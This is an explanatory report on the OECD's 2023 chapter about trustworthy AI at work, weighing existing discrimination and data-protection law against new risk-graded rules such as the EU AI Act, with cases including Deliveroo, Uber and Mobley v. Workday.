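# The OECD Employment Outlook 2023 on trustworthy AI in the workplace

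## What the OECD chapter says and what it rests on

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) is a Paris-based body of mostly high-income countries. It gathers statistics, compares its members' policies and agrees standards that members commit to working towards. It also publishes the *Employment Outlook*, an annual research report on labour markets whose advice does not bind governments. The 2023 edition, *Artificial Intelligence and the Labour Market*, came out on 11 July 2023, eight months after ChatGPT's release. Most of its chapters on AI deal with jobs, working conditions and skills. In Chapter 6, Angelica Salvi del Pero and Annelore Verhagen survey what governments were doing about the risks to workers and job seekers when employers use AI to hire, direct and judge people.

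The chapter grew out of a working paper from July 2022, *Using Artificial Intelligence in the workplace* (Salvi Del Pero, Wyckoff and Vourch, 2022). The paper catalogued the ethical risks after two meetings with outside experts, including people from IBM, Unilever, the hiring-software firm Pymetrics and several trade union federations. Germany's labour ministry supported the research programme. The paper carries the OECD's usual notice that the views are the authors' own, and by design it covers dangers and leaves opportunities mostly aside. It already contained the chapter's central idea that governments should enforce existing laws on discrimination, data protection and due process, and build new policy on top of them.

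### What "trustworthy" means

*Artificial intelligence and the labour market*, the introduction to the Outlook's chapters on AI, defines AI broadly as a machine-based system that produces predictions, recommendations or decisions for a given set of objectives (Broecke, 2023). This definition covers chatbots as well as programs that rank CVs.

Salvi del Pero and Verhagen take the meaning of "trustworthy" from the OECD AI Principles, which member countries adopted in May 2019 and updated in 2024. Under the Principles, AI should benefit people and the planet, respect human rights (including labour rights), and be robust and safe. Its use should be open and its results understandable, and those who build and run it should be accountable for how it works. Non-members such as Brazil, Singapore and Ukraine have also signed up. Broecke calls the Principles "a common aspiration", which is about right.

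Trustworthy AI in the workplace is safe, respects fundamental rights, reaches decisions about jobs in a way people can understand, and has someone accountable for it. Transparency means disclosing that AI is in use, while explainability means enabling the people it affects to understand how it reached its result. An employer who tells an applicant that software scored her video interview is being transparent, but the system is not explainable if nobody can tell her what lowered her score. Accountability means being able to link a specific person or organisation to the system's proper functioning.

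Job seekers, like employers, have a duty to be open. They can have ChatGPT write an application letter, and the FBI has warned of applicants for remote jobs who use deepfakes and stolen identities.

Salvi del Pero and Verhagen treat all these dimensions as equally important and mutually supporting, but concede that they can conflict. Making a model explainable may mean cutting it down to a few variables, which makes it less accurate, and disclosing how a system works may expose other people's data. They offer no rule for which dimension should take priority, but they do offer a modest standard of explanation, which does not require explaining the whole model. An employee whom the software passes over for promotion could get a list of the factors that counted for and against her, with their weights, or be told what would have changed the outcome, such as better English and three more years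 in her present role.

### The risks

Software can now handle a decision about staff from start to finish. It can choose who sees a vacancy, shortlist CVs, assign tasks and set bonuses. The first worry is that an applicant may lose a job without anyone having read the application or been able to intervene. The OECD Employment Outlook 2023 describes full automation of management as rare, but adds that even partial automation can leave people with less human contact and less say over their own work.

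The chapter also raises privacy concerns. Some software for supervising remote workers took frequent photographs through their laptop webcams and displayed them in a shared online space. Other products recorded emails that workers wrote but never sent. AI can also infer religion or sexual orientation from data that look harmless. Consent, the usual legal safeguard, is weak here because applicants may reasonably fear they won't get the job if they refuse.

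The chapter's example of bias is Deliveroo's shift-booking algorithm in Italy, which scored riders on reliability. A court found that this disadvantaged riders who missed a shift because of illness or a strike. The evidence on bias is mixed, though. The chapter also cites a field experiment by the economist Bo Cowgill in which, in randomly selected cases, a hiring algorithm overrode recruiters' decisions about whom to interview. The algorithm's choices led to hires who were more productive and included more women, racial minorities and candidates from non-elite colleges.

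AI monitoring can also weaken workers' right to organise. The chapter covers this only briefly and mostly refers the reader to the Outlook's chapter on collective bargaining. In its response to the Outlook, the Trade Union Advisory Committee, which represents unions at the OECD, reports that in 2020 some employers used data on their workers to watch for likely "hotspots" of unionisation (TUAC, 2023).

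AI can also improve safety or reduce it. A camera system can warn a worker who steps too close to a dangerous machine. But TUAC points to another example in the Outlook, vehicle-tracking systems that push delivery drivers to beat their own times until the pace makes the work less safe.

The last two risks are opacity and unclear responsibility, which tend to occur together. A job seeker may never learn that an algorithm rated him unsuitable and did not show him a vacancy, so he cannot contest the decision. Uber Eats couriers in the United Kingdom had to scan their faces at the start of a shift, and many couriers from ethnic minorities said that the software failed to recognise them and that they lost access to the app within 24 hours. They knew that something had gone wrong, but the complaints process made no allowance for a mistake by the technology itself. Responsibility is even harder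 to assign when a system changes as it learns from new data, or when its developer and its user are in different countries.

### Existing law, guidance and new law

The chapter argues that existing law is an important foundation but may not be enough. Every OECD country has a data protection law, and rules on discrimination and workplace safety generally apply whatever tool the employer uses. But these laws are hard to use. A rejected job applicant has to find out that software played a part, get access to it despite the vendor's intellectual property rights, and make sense of a model that its own developers may not fully understand. Many people lack the money or skills to do this, so laws that rely on individuals to bring complaints can offer little protection in practice.

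Soft law or hard law could fill the gap. Soft law consists of non-binding principles, guidelines, standards and codes of conduct. Governments can issue and revise it quickly, and in 2023 most OECD countries relied on it for rules specific to AI, the United Kingdom and Japan by choice. But nobody can enforce it, and critics speak of "ethics washing". Hard law is binding legislation that courts or authorities can enforce. It has passed through a parliament and is usually more precise, but it is slow to change. Salvi del Pero and Verhagen suggest keeping it current through regular reviews and regulatory sandboxes (supervised trials of new systems), and cite the EU's draft AI Act as an attempt to put the heaviest duties on the riskiest uses. They conclude that a coordinated mix of soft and hard law "may be necessary".

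The call for a mix of soft law and legislation is weak because it is hard to disagree with. A country that issues guidance and leaves its discrimination law unchanged already has a mix. The contested question is whether AI at work needs *new* binding rules, and the chapter leans towards yes without committing to it. It recommends that governments monitor case law to see how far existing statutes need adapting, but also that they move swiftly. These recommendations are in tension because case law takes years to accumulate, and the chapter offers soft law as a stopgap.

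They list four avenues, and describe them as options that policy makers "are already considering", which stops short of a recommendation:

- adapting workplace legislation to the use of AI;
- encouraging robust audits and certification of AI tools;
- keeping a human in the loop, meaning a person who must approve an automated decision, or can change it, before it takes effect;
- developing ways to explain in understandable terms the logic behind decisions that AI makes or supports.

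The chapter gives reasons for caution about each of the four. It was still uncertain how safety law would have to change and how it would fit with new AI laws. Audits that vendors pay for may become a formality. "Human in the loop" had no fixed legal meaning. Explanations involve trade-offs with accuracy and privacy. The chapter does not rank the four or estimate what any would cost.

### The evidence

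The chapter mainly surveys laws, bills and literature, with more than 160 references. This suits its purpose of guiding readers through the policies of 2023. It is weaker support for claims about how common the harms are, because it uses selected cases to illustrate risks and does not count how often they occur.

Several of the chapter's figures are old or come from software vendors. To show demand for rules, it cites a 2019 survey by Genesys, a vendor of call-centre systems, which questioned 4,207 employees and 1,103 employers in six countries. In that survey, 54% of workers wanted their employer to have a written policy on the ethical use of AI and bots, while 23% of employers had one. To show that people fail to notice AI, it cites a 2019 study by another vendor, Pegasystems, which questioned people as consumers. Of the respondents, 34% thought they had recently interacted with AI, but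 84% had, judging by the devices and services they used. A third figure, on how many people had "no idea" what AI is about, dates from 2017. All of these figures predate ChatGPT, and none measures harm to workers.

The argument that legal clarity also helps employers rests on a better source, a 2019 European Commission survey of 8,661 enterprises. Firms that did not use AI named liability for damage as a leading obstacle, level with lack of funding. In the OECD's own employer survey, reported in Pearson (2025), *Reaping and sharing the benefits of AI in the workforce*, 55% of employers cited high costs as a barrier, 42% a lack of skills and only 22% government regulation. The questions differ, and a firm that fears unclear liability might welcome regulation, but law does not appear to be the main barrier to adoption.

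The OECD ran that employer survey alongside a survey of workers in early 2022, questioning over 5,000 workers and over 2,000 employers in finance and manufacturing in Austria, Canada, France, Germany, Ireland, the United Kingdom and the United States. Much of the rest of the Outlook relies on these surveys, but Chapter 6 makes little use of them. The results were favourable on the whole. Four in five workers said AI had improved their performance and three in five said they enjoyed their work more, according to a later OECD policy paper, *Using AI in the workplace*. *The impact of AI on the workplace* (Lane, Williams and Broecke, 2023) adds that training and consultation were associated with better outcomes for workers. This is only a correlation, and it may arise because well-run firms both train and consult more and treat workers better in other ways.

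TUAC objected to the sample on the day the Outlook appeared. The surveys could reach only workers who were still employed at their firm after AI arrived. The OECD also surveyed employers by telephone and workers online, which left out workers without internet access. TUAC expected a strong positive bias, and it is surely right about the direction, because people who lost their job to the software or quit because of it could not answer. The Outlook acknowledges this problem for one result. More than 60% of manufacturing workers reported better physical health, but people whose health AI had damaged may already have left.

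Nobody knows how large the bias is. The OECD found little sign of job losses from AI at the time, so the missing group may have been small, although people who leave under strain are not counted as job losses. Comparisons within the sample are safer. Among all workers surveyed, 20% in both finance and manufacturing said AI had reduced their control over the order of their tasks. Among the roughly one in fifteen whom AI managed, the share was 23% in finance and 31% in manufacturing. If the unhappiest AI-managed workers had already left, the true gap is probably wider.

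The OECD's later survey of managers bears more directly on the chapter's subject. It covers algorithmic management, which is software that fully or partly automates managers' tasks such as instructing, monitoring and evaluating workers. *How widespread is algorithmic management in workplaces?* summarises the 2025 results from over 6,000 mid-level managers in six countries. In the United States, 90% of firms used at least one such tool, compared with an average of 79% in France, Germany, Italy and Spain, and 40% in Japan.

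These figures need care because the definition is very broad. A firm counts as an adopter if it has any one of 15 kinds of tool, from shift scheduling to fatigue tracking. The tool need not contain AI, and software that collects data on workers without processing it is enough. A law that covers only AI would miss many of these tools. The gaps between countries are wider for the tools with the most at stake. About 90% of the American firms used evaluation tools, compared with 35% of the European firms. *The AI Act may not reach most workplace surveillance* (Stan, 2026) reports from the same research that 67% of US firms used software to sanction workers, compared with 4% of European firms.

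Nearly two-thirds of the managers who used the tools had at least one concern about them. The most common was unclear accountability for wrong decisions (28%), followed by the inability to follow the software's logic and inadequate protection of workers' health (27% each). Managers have some reason to defend their own tools, and 60% said the tools improved their decisions, yet they reported the same problems that Salvi del Pero and Verhagen had drawn from the literature. Nearly 90% also said that their firm had some safeguard in place, such as guidelines, audits or consultation of workers. The OECD says research is still needed on whether the safeguards work.

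The OECD repeated the worker and employer surveys in 2026 with a much larger sample of over 22,000 workers and over 8,000 employers, and widened them to more sectors and to 13 countries (14 by the count in the first results). Canada and France, two of the original seven countries, dropped out, which limits comparison over time. The first brief, the OECD's *The employment impact of AI*, appeared on 1 December 2026 and covers employment, hiring and job security. It finds no widespread displacement of workers, but a larger risk for early-career and low-skilled workers and for those at large employers. Of the employers using AI, 39% had added staff over the year and 11% had cut staff, according to Kommersant's *ИИ редко приводит к увольнениям* (2026). The 2022 answers and the 2025 survey of managers remain the OECD's main survey evidence on privacy, bias, explanations and accountability. The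 larger sample does not by itself resolve TUAC's objection, because a survey of a firm's staff still misses people who have left.

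## The case for relying on existing law and guidance

The UK government's March 2023 White Paper, *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation*, sets out the fullest case for managing without new AI laws. British law already forbids discrimination, unsafe workplaces and careless handling of personal data, whether a manager or a program does the harm, so the government saw no need for an AI statute. It published five principles (safety, transparency and explainability, fairness, accountability, and a way to contest decisions) and left existing regulators, such as the Health and Safety Executive and the Equality and Human Rights Commission, to decide what each principle requires in their own field. The same technique can be harmless in one sector and dangerous in another, and the sector's own regulator is best placed to judge the danger.

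In 2021, Japan's economy ministry had similarly deemed binding requirements across all AI systems "unnecessary at the moment" and focused on guidance for companies.

The best argument for guidance is that it can be issued faster than legislation. The European Commission proposed its AI Act in April 2021, ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, and in mid-2023 the European Parliament was still adding rules to cover it. Guidance can also explain a vague statute in terms a small firm can follow. Salvi del Pero and Verhagen cite a guide to data-driven hiring tools that a British government unit wrote with the recruitment industry's trade body, and a Singaporean toolkit for checking a system's performance against its developer's claims.

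Employers' bodies like this approach, though not all of them go as far as the British government did. The World Employment Confederation, which represents the recruitment and staffing industry, responded to the Outlook in *OECD urges to prepare for AI revolution* (2023). It said the industry already had its own principles for ethical AI, but it also backed the OECD's call for "concrete policy actions" and did not claim that existing law was enough.

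Critics reply that voluntary ethics can be "ethics washing", a show of concern that changes nothing. In one of the studies behind this charge, McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill (2018) gave 63 students and 105 professional software developers ethical dilemmas from their work. Those who had first read their profession's code of ethics answered no differently from the others. This counts against codes of conduct, but less so against guidance from a regulator that can fine people. In November 2024 the UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, reported on its audits of firms that sell AI hiring tools. It found that some tools let recruiters filter out candidates with certain protected characteristics, and others guessed gender and ethnicity from a name. It made almost 300 recommendations, and the firms accepted nearly all of them. The firms had volunteered for the audits,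 so the worst vendors may have stayed away.

Neither country has changed its approach much since. The Labour government that took office in July 2024 promised binding rules for developers of the most powerful models, not for employers, and had introduced no bill by the end of 2025. Japan passed an AI Promotion Act in May 2025, but it contains no penalties. Companies are expected to cooperate with government policy, and the state can investigate and advise them.

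All of this depends on whether the old laws really do reach decisions that software makes.

### Discrimination

The Deliveroo case is the best evidence that existing law can deal with AI in the workplace. Riders in Italy booked their shifts for the coming week in an app, which opened the calendar each Monday at 11:00, 15:00 and 17:00. Riders with the best scores got in first and took the busiest slots. The score combined reliability, which fell if a rider booked a shift and did not log in within 15 minutes of its start, and engagement, which rose if the rider worked many peak periods. A rider who missed a Friday evening shift therefore booked later the next time, found fewer slots left, and had less chance to rebuild the score.

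Deliveroo's rule was the same for everyone, but a neutral-looking rule is indirect discrimination if it puts a protected group at a disadvantage without adequate justification. The court in Bologna held that Deliveroo's ranking did this because it ignored why a rider was absent. Italian law protects workers from disadvantage for union activity, including strikes. The court ordered Deliveroo to pay €50,000 to the unions that had sued.

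The court could decide the case without anyone reading the code, because Italian discrimination law moves part of the burden of proof to the defendant once the claimant has shown facts that suggest discrimination. Deliveroo never explained in detail how its ranking worked, and this counted against it. The company objected that the court had judged hypothetical cases rather than any actual rider's. It had already dropped the system in November 2020.

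The scoring rules were simple, though, and riders could describe them. An applicant rejected by a model that ranks CVs on hundreds of features has no such rule to point to.

The result was less satisfying in a British case about face scans at Uber Eats. Pa Edrissa Manjang, a courier, sued under the Equality Act 2010 after the app locked him out, and the Equality and Human Rights Commission helped fund his case. After several years, Manjang got a financial settlement from Uber in March 2024, but no tribunal ruled on whether the software discriminated, so other couriers have no precedent to rely on.

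### Explanation

General employment law can also punish an employer who cannot explain a decision. In *Gilbert v Transfield Services* (2013), a New Zealand company dismissed a man partly on the results of a computerised psychometric test. The Employment Relations Act 2000 entitles workers to comment before an employer decides to dismiss them. Salvi del Pero and Verhagen report that the company could not explain the results and did not seem to understand them, so Gilbert had nothing to comment on, and the court held the dismissal invalid. It isn't clear whether the test used AI, but the law applied either way, which is an advantage of relying on general law.

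A ruling like this requires employers to explain their decisions but doesn't specify how. The chapter describes two kinds of explanation, a list of weighted factors and a counterfactual (what would have changed the outcome), which can differ widely for the same decision. Suppose software scores candidates for promotion, the pass mark is 70, and an employee gets 62. The list might show that her sales results added 15 points, her English took off 6 and a gap in her employment took off 9. The counterfactual might include only better English and slightly higher sales. That is more useful if she wants to try again next year, but it omits the gap, which she would need to know about for a discrimination claim if she had been on maternity leave. Usually more than one set of changes would have raised her score to 70, and the employer chooses which to mention. Salvi del Pero and Verhagen say only that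 counterfactuals "would need to be checked for fairness".

The Court of Justice of the European Union has since clarified, in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (February 2025), what companies must explain about automated decisions. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit check. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in such decisions. The court held that a complex formula does not satisfy this requirement. The company must explain, in terms the customer can follow, which of her data it used and how. Telling her how far different data would have changed the result may be enough. A company that claims the information is a trade secret must give it to a court or regulator, which weighs the customer's right to an explanation against the company's interest in secrecy.

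This is a strong right, and it comes from a law that does not refer to AI. The reasoning is not limited to credit, so a job applicant could also use the right if the decision about her was automated in the GDPR's sense.

### Automated decisions

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" that has legal or similarly significant effects on them. It has three exceptions. An organisation may automate such a decision fully if:

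- this is necessary for entering into or performing a contract with the person;
- EU or national law authorises it and contains suitable safeguards;
- the person has given explicit consent.

Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still demand that a human step in, give their own view and contest the outcome.

Salvi del Pero and Verhagen conclude that Article 22 "effectively prohibits" fully automated management, because workers can rarely give free consent. They are probably right about consent, but the conclusion doesn't follow, because an employer can use the contract exception instead. Europe's data protection authorities said in their 2018 guidelines that an employer that receives tens of thousands of applications for one post may need software to filter out the irrelevant ones, and that this can count as necessary for entering into a contract. "Necessary" is a strict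 test, and an employer with forty applicants would fail it. In November 2025, however, the Commission proposed relaxing the wording so that the exception could apply even where a human could have made the decision.

The word "solely" leaves a wider gap. Article 22 does not apply if a person really decides and the software only advises, so much depends on how much the human has to do. Dutch judges have differed on this in cases against Uber. The chapter cites a ruling that Uber broke Article 22 when it deactivated five drivers' accounts. This appears to be a default judgment that the Amsterdam District Court gave in February 2021 without hearing Uber. A few weeks later, the same court heard Uber in a similar case, brought in 2020 by drivers whom the company had accused of fraud. The court accepted that staff had reviewed the deactivations and ruled that Uber had not broken Article 22. The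 Amsterdam Court of Appeal reversed this for some of the drivers in April 2023, because Uber had not shown that its reviewers' part was much more than symbolic. Uber then failed to give two drivers the explanation the court had ordered, and a judge made it pay €584,000 in penalties.

The EU's top court narrowed the gap further in *SCHUFA* (December 2023). SCHUFA, a German credit-scoring agency, argued that only the banks made decisions. The court held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. The same reasoning should apply to hiring. If a vendor's software ranks applicants and recruiters hardly ever look below the top twenty, the ranking is arguably the decision, even if a recruiter formally rejects the rest. But the court has not yet ruled on such a case, and an applicant would have to prove how recruiters use the ranking.

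Article 22 restricts fully automated management without banning it, and mostly does not cover partly automated management, which is far more common. A country that relies on existing law can also weaken it, as the UK has done. Its Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaces the old restriction with a general permission to automate significant decisions, as long as the organisation tells people and offers them human review. Stricter limits remain for decisions that use sensitive data such as health or ethnicity.

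### Finding out, and suing

All these cases began with someone who knew that software was involved. The riders and drivers worked through an app every day, while rejected job applicants usually have only a rejection email, if that. More than 80% of US employers use AI tools in hiring, according to surveys reported in Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026), yet there has been little litigation. Experts suspect that this is because of the obstacles the chapter lists, starting with applicants not knowing about the software. The lack of litigation could also mean that the tools do little harm, so it is poor evidence for either explanation.

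*Mobley v. Workday* is the main test of whether applicants can overcome these obstacles. Derek Mobley applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that used Workday's recruitment software, and all of them turned him down. In 2023 he sued Workday, not the employers, for discrimination by race, age and disability. The case is largely about disparate impact, the closest US equivalent of indirect discrimination.

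Workday replied that it was not an employer and so could not break employment law. According to the law firm Maynard Nexsen, the court let the case continue because Mobley had plausibly alleged that Workday acts as its customers' agent and therefore counts as an employer under the federal statutes. More than 11,500 organisations use Workday's software, so one claim against the vendor could achieve as much accountability as thousands of claims against its customers.

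The plaintiffs have won most of the preliminary rulings since. In May 2025 Judge Rita Lin let Mobley notify other applicants over 40 so they could join the age claim. In March 2026 she held that the federal age discrimination law protects job applicants, as well as employees, from disparate impact, though two federal appeals courts have held the opposite, according to HR Dive (2026). In June she ruled that California's discrimination law can apply to Workday even when both the applicant and the job are outside the state, because the company allegedly acted from its headquarters there. She also allowed a claim that the software picks up signs of illness, such as gaps in employment, to proceed. None of these rulings decides whether the software discriminates. Workday denies that it does, and says its tools assess only qualifications and make no hiring decisions.

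The latest filings show how hard that will be to prove. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) reports that more than 15,000 people have joined the age claim, and that Workday asked the judge on 10 November 2026 to break up the group. Members must show that Workday's AI features scored, sorted, ranked or screened them, and Workday argues that for the overwhelming majority "there is no evidence" of this. Customers turn the features on and set them up. Workday says that, of the employers in the plaintiffs' declarations, 112 had turned on a feature and nearly 500 had not, and that applicants report the same rejections and silence from both groups. The data Workday handed over contain no ages, so the plaintiffs' expert did not analyse age.

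These are one side's arguments, and the comparison between employers may be a good defence. The rest is awkward for supporters of existing law, because after three years of litigation, with a court's power to demand documents, most of these applicants apparently still cannot establish whether the software ever assessed them. US discrimination law forbids a biased result but doesn't require anyone to tell applicants that a machine scored them.

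The plaintiffs in a second Californian lawsuit are trying to get round this problem by relying on consumer-reporting laws, which were written for credit and background checks. They accuse Eightfold AI, another hiring-software company, of compiling reports on applicants without their knowledge or consent. If the plaintiffs win, applicants would have a right to see and correct such reports.

### The federal retreat in the United States

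Existing law also needs someone to enforce it. Charlotte Burrows is a former chair of the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces US discrimination law at work. In *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age*, Burrows (2026) argues that the 1964 Civil Rights Act suits AI well because its test for any screening device is whether the device measures what the job requires. She also wants Congress to pass new laws, and calls civil rights law one of the few tools available until then.

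The EEOC has largely stopped using the theory of disparate impact. In April 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to abandon it. The EEOC had published guidance on how the theory applies to hiring algorithms and had cited that guidance in the Workday case, but later deleted it, according to Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action*. An internal memo then told staff to close every pending charge based only on disparate impact by 30 September 2025. Complainants got letters giving them 90 days to sue on their own, according to Franczek's *EEOC to Close All Pending Disparate Impact Investigations by September 30, 2025* (2025).

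The agency went further in 2026. Colosimo writes in *EEOC Revises National Enforcement Plan* that the plan it adopted on 4 June plays down disparate impact "to the maximum degree possible" and makes corporate diversity programmes a target. Five days later, at the EEOC chair's request, the Justice Department issued a legal opinion on whether disparate-impact liability is constitutional. Greene (2026) reports in *Trump Administration Moves to Stop Collecting Demographic Data on U.S. Workers* that in July the commissioners voted 2–1 to propose ending the yearly counts of workers by sex and race that larger employers have had to file since 1966. The EEOC also plans to withdraw its decades-old guidelines on how an employer can justify a selection test that screens out more of one group than another. The law firm Ogletree reported that final action was tentatively scheduled for November 2026, to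 take effect in January 2027, but had found no final rule at the time of writing.

Congress wrote disparate impact into the Civil Rights Act, so the president cannot repeal it by executive order, and Mobley's case continues without the EEOC. But enforcement now depends almost entirely on private lawsuits, which applicants struggle to bring. A hostile government could neglect a new AI law just as easily.

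Some states have taken a middle course by amending their existing discrimination statutes. Since January 2026, Illinois has forbidden employers to use AI that has a discriminatory effect, or to use postcodes as a stand-in for race and other protected traits, and has required them to disclose when they use AI. Connecticut has amended its human rights law so that using an automated tool is no defence to a discrimination claim, though evidence of anti-bias testing can count in the employer's favour. Washington Legal Foundation's *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* (2026) describes both laws and adds that Illinois has postponed the detailed rules on what employers' notices must contain. These amendments are new binding law about AI at work, but existing agencies and courts apply them, which is close to what the chapter means by adapting existing legislation.

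### Compensation

When the chapter appeared, the EU was planning to make it easier to claim damages for harm caused by AI. The AI Liability Directive, which the Commission proposed in September 2022, would have covered violations of fundamental rights, including discrimination and breaches of privacy. Claimants would still have had to show fault, but courts could then have presumed that the fault led to the AI system's harmful output unless the defendant proved otherwise. Courts could also have ordered companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would drop the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, and formally withdrew it later that year.

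The revised Product Liability Directive did pass, and it applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. It treats software as a product and makes manufacturers pay for damage from defects without proof of fault, so a warehouse worker injured by a faulty AI-guided machine will have a better claim than before. The directive covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, and damage to property or private data. It does not help someone who loses a job to a biased ranking, because its preamble says that discrimination, breaches of privacy and purely financial losses do not by themselves give rise to liability. Victims of discrimination have to rely on national discrimination law and the GDPR's right to compensation, and they have to prove what the software did.

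### What would settle the question

Judge Lin will hear both sides on 9 March 2027. If the case reaches a verdict, even one in Workday's favour, that will be proof that courts can examine a hiring algorithm on its merits under existing law. If she breaks up the group because nobody can tell whom the software scored, that would be good evidence that discrimination statutes need to be supplemented with a right for applicants to be told they were scored and a duty for employers to keep records. The equivalent test in Europe is a hiring case that applies *SCHUFA* to a vendor's ranking.

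Court cases only show what happens to people who sue. To learn what happens to everyone else, a regulator could test a random sample of hiring tools, including those from vendors who would not volunteer, and compare the number that disadvantage a protected group with the number that drew a complaint. If the two numbers were close, existing law and guidance would probably be enough. The British regulator has done part of this through voluntary audits, and it already has the legal power to make them compulsory.

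## The case for new AI laws graded by risk

Supporters of new AI laws want vendors and employers to test, document and disclose their systems before using them on anyone, because lawsuits come after the harm. Deliveroo had already dropped its ranking by the time the court in Bologna ruled against it. Lawsuits can compensate people and may deter other employers, but applicants who never hear about the software don't sue. The European Commission's *AI Act*, an overview of the EU law of that name, gives opacity as a main reason for the law. According to the Commission, people often can't find out why a system reached a result, which makes it hard to tell whether a hiring decision was unfair. The Commission considers the protection in existing legislation "insufficient".

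Duties of this kind cost money, and much workplace software is harmless. A program that ranks CVs probably needs a bias test, but one that books meeting rooms doesn't. Salvi del Pero and Verhagen see merit in grading the duties by risk, because this concentrates oversight on the uses that can do the most damage and lets legislators update the list of risky uses as the technology changes.

The argument holds only if companies carry out the duties, which usually requires someone to check, and if the duties reduce harm. Passing a law doesn't guarantee either. For example, a firm can commission an audit on time every year that does nothing to reduce harm.

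### The EU's rules for employment

The AI Act sorts uses of AI into four levels. It bans a few, attaches detailed duties to high-risk systems, requires companies to disclose some others, such as chatbots, and leaves the rest alone. Salvi del Pero and Verhagen described the Commission's 2021 proposal. The law that the EU adopted in 2024 keeps the four levels but changes many of the details.

In employment, the high-risk list covers software used to recruit and select people, including software that targets job advertisements, and software used for decisions on terms of work, promotion and dismissal. It also covers software that monitors and evaluates workers, or that allocates tasks according to their behaviour or personal traits. The 2021 proposal had covered all task allocation. The European Commission's *Employment* page gives examples. A scheduler that ranks workers by punctuality, missed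 shifts and customer ratings, and gives the top-ranked the most important shifts, is high-risk. Deliveroo's system would presumably have been high-risk too, if it contained AI. A tool that matches employees to free desks is not on the list, and neither is one that helps a candidate tailor a CV, because the candidate controls it.

Under the 2021 proposal, every use on the list was high-risk. The final Act lets a provider (the organisation that markets a system it developed or had developed) exempt a listed system that poses no significant risk. The system must do no more than perform a narrow procedural task, improve work a human has already finished, look for patterns in past human decisions, or prepare for a human assessment. Scheduling interviews and checking a lawyer's bar membership both qualify. The provider assesses this itself and must document its reasons, as the law firm Lewis Silkin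 explains in *AI recruitment*.

Providers assess for themselves whether a listed system is exempt from the high-risk rules. This could have undermined the rules, but the exemption has a limit. A listed system that profiles people is always high-risk, according to L&E Global's *What Does the AI Act Mean for Employers?*, and software that scores applicants profiles them almost by definition. A provider also cannot claim the exemption simply by keeping a human in the loop, according to McCann FitzGerald's *Employment Spotlight*, which covers the Commission's draft guidelines of May 2026. Some cases remain borderline. For example, the Commission would exempt a system that extracts information from CVs and files it in a database for recruiters to search, reasoning that it does not materially affect selection. But if the software misreads foreign qualifications, recruiters may not find the people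 who hold them.

The provider of a high-risk system must manage its risks, use suitable data, document how it works, build in logging and human oversight, and make it accurate, robust and secure. Most of this was already in the proposal. Hiring-software providers generally check their own compliance, because biometric systems are currently the only listed uses that can require an outside assessor. Testing for racial bias requires data on race, which the GDPR restricts, so the Act lets providers use such data under strict safeguards. A 2026 amendment extended this permission to deployers, the organisations that use a system, but did not require them to test.

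At work the deployer is usually the employer. The European Commission's *Article 26* sets out its duties for high-risk systems, which include:

- giving oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority;
- making sure that any input data it controls are relevant and sufficiently representative;
- keeping the system's automatic logs for at least six months;
- telling workers' representatives and the affected workers before using the system in the workplace;
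- telling anyone about whom the system makes, or helps to make, a decision;
- suspending the system and alerting the provider and the authorities if it appears to present a risk.

After 2021, the EU added the duties to inform workers and applicants. Those duties and the logs would help applicants like those suing Workday show that the software assessed them. But an employer that keeps logs only for the six-month minimum may have deleted them before an applicant finds a lawyer.

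Article 86 of the European Union's AI Act also adds a right to an explanation. People can ask the deployer for "clear and meaningful explanations of the role of the AI system" in a decision, and for the decision's main elements. The decision must affect them significantly, in a way they consider harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The right is broader than Article 22 of the GDPR because the decision need not be fully automated. A job applicant could ask for an explanation even if a recruiter read the software's score and then rejected her.

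The Act also bans AI that infers people's emotions at work, except for medical or safety reasons. The 2021 proposal would have allowed such systems if employers told people about them. The ban has applied since February 2025 and is the one major employment rule clearly in effect.

Yusifli, a doctoral researcher, objects to the Act's whole design. The Act borrows its framework from product safety, and Yusifli thinks this framework does too little to address the imbalance of power between employers and workers.

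### The delay

The chapter expected the Act to take effect in 2025. The EU first set 2 August 2026 for the duties on high-risk hiring and management systems, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) moved them to 2 December 2027. The regulation was published in the Official Journal on 24 July 2026, nine days before the original deadline, and some web pages still give the old date. The new date is more than six and a half years after the Commission's proposal, which bears out the chapter's warning that hard law is slow.

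The reasons for waiting are practical. Companies that follow an official European standard are presumed to comply, but the standards were late, so each vendor would have had to guess what "sufficiently representative" data are. EU countries were also supposed to name their supervisory authorities by August 2025. About a year later, the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* counted only five that had notified the Commission of a designated contact point, with three more awaiting a final national decision.

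The delay makes applicants and workers wait another 16 months for the Act's protections. It also gives vendors longer to use an exemption that was already in the original Act. Under Article 111, the Act covers a high-risk system already on the market before the deadline only if its design later changes significantly. A vendor could launch a CV-ranking tool in November 2027 and go on selling the same model to new customers without meeting the new duties. How much the exemption matters depends on how often vendors redesign their products, and hiring software changes quickly.

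Late standards justify postponing the deadline, but not permanently exempting older systems. The EU could have given those systems a later deadline of their own, as it did for systems intended for public authorities, which must comply by August 2030.

In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, Raposo (2026) criticizes the delay from the opposite side, arguing that the Act demands too much of high-risk systems. Raposo calls the changes "more cosmetic than real" because they allow more time without reducing the burden. The core duties do remain, so the delay will have achieved little if the standards are still missing in late 2027.

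The right to an explanation has formally applied since August 2026 because the EU did not postpone it. But it covers only high-risk systems, and the rules that classify systems as high-risk do not apply until December 2027. Until then, an applicant who wants an explanation would be safer relying on the GDPR.

### Canada and the United States

Two North American bills that the chapter discussed have so far not become law. Canada's Artificial Intelligence and Data Act, which would have required plain-language explanations, lapsed when Parliament's session ended in January 2025. Members of Congress have introduced the Algorithmic Accountability Act several times since 2019, but it has not passed.

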